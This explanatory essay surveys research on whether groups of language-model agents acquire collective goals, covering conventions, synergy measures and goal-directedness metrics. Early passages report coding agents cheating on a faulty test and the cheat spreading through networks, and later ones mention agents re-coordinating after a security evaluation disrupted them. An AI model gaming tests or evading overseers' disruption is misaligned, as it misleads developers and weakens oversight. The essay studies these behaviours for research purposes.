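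To test how far one cheat could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters among the others rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 per cent.

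On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. This is evidence against the networks having acquired a goal of getting code accepted by any means, since they should have carried such a goal over to new work. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next within the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so the habit was mostly confined to a single agent's conversation.

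The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Unlike agreement in the naming game, passing the test was each cheating agent's own goal.

### Conventions, contagions and goals

The three kinds of pattern can look alike from a distance, because in each case many agents end up doing the same thing.

| | Convention | Contagion | Collective goal |
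|---|---|---|---|
| Why the pattern lasts | Each member does best by matching the others | Members keep copying what they see | The group steers towards an outcome |
| After a small disturbance | The usual habits restore it | It spreads again if members can still see it | The group restores it |
| When the usual route is blocked | It stops or changes | It stops | The group looks for another route |

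On this comparison, the naming game produces conventions and Vaid's teams show a contagion. De Marzo's populations fall in between, since their agents follow the majority without any reward for matching it. Equilibria or chains of individual choices can explain all three without a group agent. Flint Ashery and colleagues describe a convention as "an unintended consequence of individuals attempting to coordinate locally".

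These patterns are also arguably the first stage of collective preferences. De Marzo and colleagues already write of a "collective preference" for the opinion that a population reaches from an even split. A tipped population's opinion can differ from what its members would choose alone, and it influences what each of them does next. It should also survive the gradual replacement of agents, because newcomers would read the same list. We would expect all of this of a group's preference, but there is no sign that the population acts to protect its opinion.

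The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests how that might change. If events or operators keep breaking up groups of agents, the groups that remain will tend to be those with the most persistent goals. It also suggests, more speculatively, that ambitious goals spread within a group because agents that hold them have more reason to recruit others. But both arguments start with agents that already have goals, so they explain how a goal could take over a group better than how a group could acquire a goal that no member has.

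*AI: the swarm is here* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes agents in an OpenAI security evaluation that found another way to coordinate after OpenAI disrupted their first method. The agents adapted as a group, but Baronchelli finds no evidence that they had adopted a new goal. They were all pursuing the objective the evaluation had given them.

A better test would let a population in the naming game settle on a word, then allow its agents to choose their partners, send messages and keep a public list of who had used which word. If the agents shunned or corrected anyone who used another word, they would be defending the convention, though perhaps only because they lost points for mismatches. The researchers could then award more points for the other word. Agents that cared only about their scores should eventually agree to switch. If they kept enforcing the old word even though it lowered every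 agent's score, and continued to do so as new agents replaced the old ones, the convention would begin to look like something the population wanted.

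## Measuring unity and goal-directedness in groups of language models

Unity and goal-directedness are separate properties, though a population would appear to have both if it kept enforcing a word that lowered every member's score. A group is unified to the extent that its behaviour depends on its members jointly, and a system is goal-directed to the extent that it uses its abilities to reach some goal. Researchers have measured unity in groups of language models, but most of their work on goal-directedness concerns single models.

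### Information that no member carries alone

Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and a moment later a light comes on or stays off. How well we can predict the light from their choices depends on how it works. (One bit is enough information to settle a fifty-fifty question.)

| How the light works | Information from A alone | From B alone | From both | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B copies A; the light comes on if A chose 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
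| They choose independently; the light comes on if A chose 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | Unique to A |
| They choose independently; the light comes on if their choices differ | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | Synergistic |

Logicians call the last rule "exclusive or". If we know only that A chose 1, the light is still equally likely to be on or off, but if we know both choices, we know which it is. Synergy is information about an outcome that we can get from the parts together but not from any single part.

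Synergy differs from correlation. In the first row, A and B are perfectly correlated, but there is no synergy because either choice alone predicts the light. In the last row, no two of A, B and the light are correlated, yet any two of them determine the third.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a group's behaviour is emergent only if the group carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters to the task. They split up the total information as follows:

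I(A, B; light) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Measuring the information from A, from B and from both gives only three equations for four unknowns, so a researcher has to choose among several rival definitions of redundancy. The number of terms also grows so fast with the number of agents that nobody can calculate them all for six or more.

### Ten agents guess a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know how many others were playing or what the others had guessed.

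If the target is 84 and all ten agents guess 8, the total is 80, which is too low. If they all switch to 9, the total is 90, which is too high. Identical agents can alternate between these two totals forever. To reach 84, the agents have to guess differently from one another, for example with six guessing 8 and four guessing 9.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a persona for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third also told agents to consider what others might guess and to adjust their guesses to complement the group.

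One test of synergy uses the group's error, *V*, which is the total minus the target. If *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess, the score is

*S* = I(*V* now; *V* next round) − Σₖ I(*X*ₖ now; *V* next round)

A positive score means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the members' guesses do, adding up the information from each guess. Suppose ten agents alternate between high and low guesses in perfect step. The group's error then gives one bit about the next error, but so does each agent's guess, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. A group that moves in lockstep can therefore look unified and still score very low.

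A second test measures how much information the current guesses of two agents together give about their next guesses, beyond what either current guess gives alone.

Small samples can show synergy by chance, so Riedl compared each group with scrambled versions of its own data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round destroys any lasting roles. Shuffling short blocks of rounds disrupts how agents adapt to one another over time. Riedl also subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that follow the midpoint strategy and ignore one another.

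| | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| *p*-value for synergy in the whole group | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| *p*-value for predicting the group's next error from three agents | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The third prompt produced the fewest groups with synergy between pairs, but it was the only prompt under which three agents' guesses reliably predicted the group's next error. The third agent's guesses added almost nothing to the best pair's predictive power, which suggests that the agents' guesses mostly moved together. Riedl concludes that this prompt turned a collection of individuals into an integrated, goal-directed unit. But these groups did not find the target significantly more often than the others. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but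 groups that had more of both in the first ten rounds did better.

### How strong the evidence is

The evidence about any single group is weak. On the whole-group test, about 3.5 per cent of groups had a *p*-value below 0.05, less than the roughly 5 per cent we would expect by chance. Riedl's case depends on pooling the groups, which gave a *p*-value below 10⁻¹⁶.

The results also depend on the choice of control. When Riedl sorted guesses into three bands instead of two and removed steady trends, the pairwise test found synergy with the first two prompts but not the third (*p* = 0.991). With the midpoint programs as the control, it found synergy only with the third (*p* = 0.025). A developer could not rely on these tests to decide whether a particular team had become a unit.

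Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per prompt.

| Model | Success, plain | Success, personas | Success, personas and thinking about others | Pooled *p*-value, whole-group test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.00024 |

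All four models passed the pooled pairwise test. Gemini's groups succeeded most often but failed the pooled whole-group test, although they passed a different version of it with the second and third prompts. Most groups of the small Llama model never stopped swinging between too high and too low. When Qwen3 agents were told that 8 was too low and 9 too high, they got stuck rereading the instructions, apparently without realising that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

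### Why synergy does not reveal a goal

The two agents and the light have as much synergy as possible, but nobody would say they want the light on. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) makes a similar point about the Game of Life, which produces moving shapes without any objective. Riedl also warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, since very simple systems can have it.

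Even when a group has a goal, we cannot infer the goal from its synergy score. If Riedl's agents had aimed to overshoot the target by ten, and their guesses had varied around the higher total exactly as they really varied around the lower one, every score would have been the same. The calculation depends on which guesses and errors occur together, not on whether the error is zero or ten.

We know the goal in this game because it is in every agent's prompt. The third prompt even told the agents to complement one another. The experiment can therefore show that agents with a shared goal may become more integrated, but it cannot show that a group has acquired a goal its members lack.

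### How fully a model pursues its task

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't make full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with this formula:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

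In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has some error. Suppose random choices produce towers of 15 cm on average, and the model would reach 17 cm if it made full use of its abilities but actually reaches 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. To estimate what the model could achieve, the researchers asked it only to estimate one block's height, then simulated how well it would choose blocks if it made errors of that size.

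Most of the eight models tested in early 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before moving on. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square, and trained small programs called probes to read its internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. In some grids, the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were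 towards the key. A team of such models might collect useless keys only because its members share this habit.

### What changes with a group

To apply Everitt and colleagues' formula to a team, we have to decide what the team is able to do. Suppose the members of a code review team, tested separately, find ten flaws between them, but the final report lists six because the lead agent lost the other four. Random checking would find two. If the team's ability is the sum of its members' abilities, its goal-directedness is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. If we treat the lead agent's mistake as a limit on the team's ability, six is the best the team can do and its goal-directedness is 1.

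The researcher also has to choose which goal to test for. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal given in the prompt, but a goal that no member holds would not be in any prompt. We could still put such a goal into the formula, but a high score might be a side effect of the group pursuing something else. For example, a consultancy could win a lot of repeat business simply because its proposals were good, even if repeat business was not its goal.

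Adding a second agent also makes the calculations much harder. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives the example of two mice competing for cheese. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The work to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Looking inside the models may not help either, because a group's plan could be split between several models and a shared file.

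### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer from behaviour the rewards that would explain it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the answer is never unique, since even a reward of zero for everything fits. Jørgensen and colleagues' causal test excludes trivial agents of that kind, but many other candidates remain. In an experiment in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, the best strategy for reaching any square in a goal region always headed for the nearer squares, so it fitted the goal of reaching only those squares equally well.

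In a group, it is also possible that only the members have goals. In a version of Riedl's game, five agents might want a total of 100 and the other five a total of 300, with each learning only whether the total is too high or too low for its own target. The first five would lower their guesses to 0 and the others would raise theirs to the maximum of 50, so the total would settle at 250. No agent would want 250, but if we briefly forced one to guess 20, the total would return to 250 when we stopped.

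We could test whether the group wants 250, as an observer might conclude, by raising the maximum guess to 60. A group that wanted 250 would stay there, but these agents would move to 300, because the five with the higher target could now reach it. *DIML* (2026) notes that many sets of individual rewards can explain the same equilibrium, so even the members' goals may be impossible to work out without changing the rules like this.

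### Where the group ends

To measure a group's goals, we first need to know which agents belong to it. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents a shared place to store notes without telling them it was shared. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the result by a number it did not have. Another agent had the missing number, 39, and needed the 34. Each saved its own number, found the other's and submitted the correct answer, 1,326. When each agent had a private store instead, no pair succeeded in 50 runs, compared with 49 and 47 out of 50 with the shared store in two independent versions of the experiment.

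A developer who thought of these agents as four separate workers would have missed the pair. The pair depended on one ordinary sentence in the prompt, which told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. At least one GPT-6 Astra agent read another's note in all 50 runs with that sentence and in 1 without it.

However, exchanging information is not enough to make agents members of the same group. The other two agents in the same run were working separately on unrelated problems and happened to save their answers under the same name. One of them read the other's answer, 77, decided it was wrong and correctly submitted 52.

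Whether any member holds the group's goal can also depend on where we draw the group's boundary. If we include the developer, a member may hold a goal that none of the models holds.

### What the members already want

We have to measure the goals of a group's members before we can say that none of them holds a particular goal. Flint and colleagues did something similar when they recorded each model's first choice of word.

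A single model may not have one consistent set of preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that models often prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single ranking can explain. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. A model might therefore reject a goal in a short interview but favour it mid-task, because the two situations bring out different rankings. Researchers would need to test members with the kinds of messages they receive in the group.

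### Studies that come close

No study from 2026 appears to have inferred the goal of a group of language models from the group's behaviour, but some have measured related things. *Superminds Test* (2026) describes an agent that posts problems on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to find out whether the community can solve what its members cannot. This tests the community's ability, not its aims. *TerraLingua* (2026) labelled group behaviour in a simulated world with terms such as "hierarchy" and "division of labor", but had no label for a collective goal. *Human Values Matter* (2026) used GPT-5 to search agents' logs for behaviours including power-seeking and deception, and attributed these to individual agents.

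*MA-UITD* (2026) is closer, because it infers rewards from the behaviour of agents that respond to one another. But it infers a separate reward for each agent. A researcher could compare its predictions with those of a model that has one reward for the whole group.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that future research combine their causal framework with measures like Everitt and colleagues' to detect goals that emerge in groups. According to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), a practical obstacle is that social simulations rarely give agents distinct objectives. If all the members want the same thing, it is hard to tell their goal from the group's. The game with two targets would avoid this problem, because researchers would assign every target and could work out in advance what total the members' separate aims should produce.
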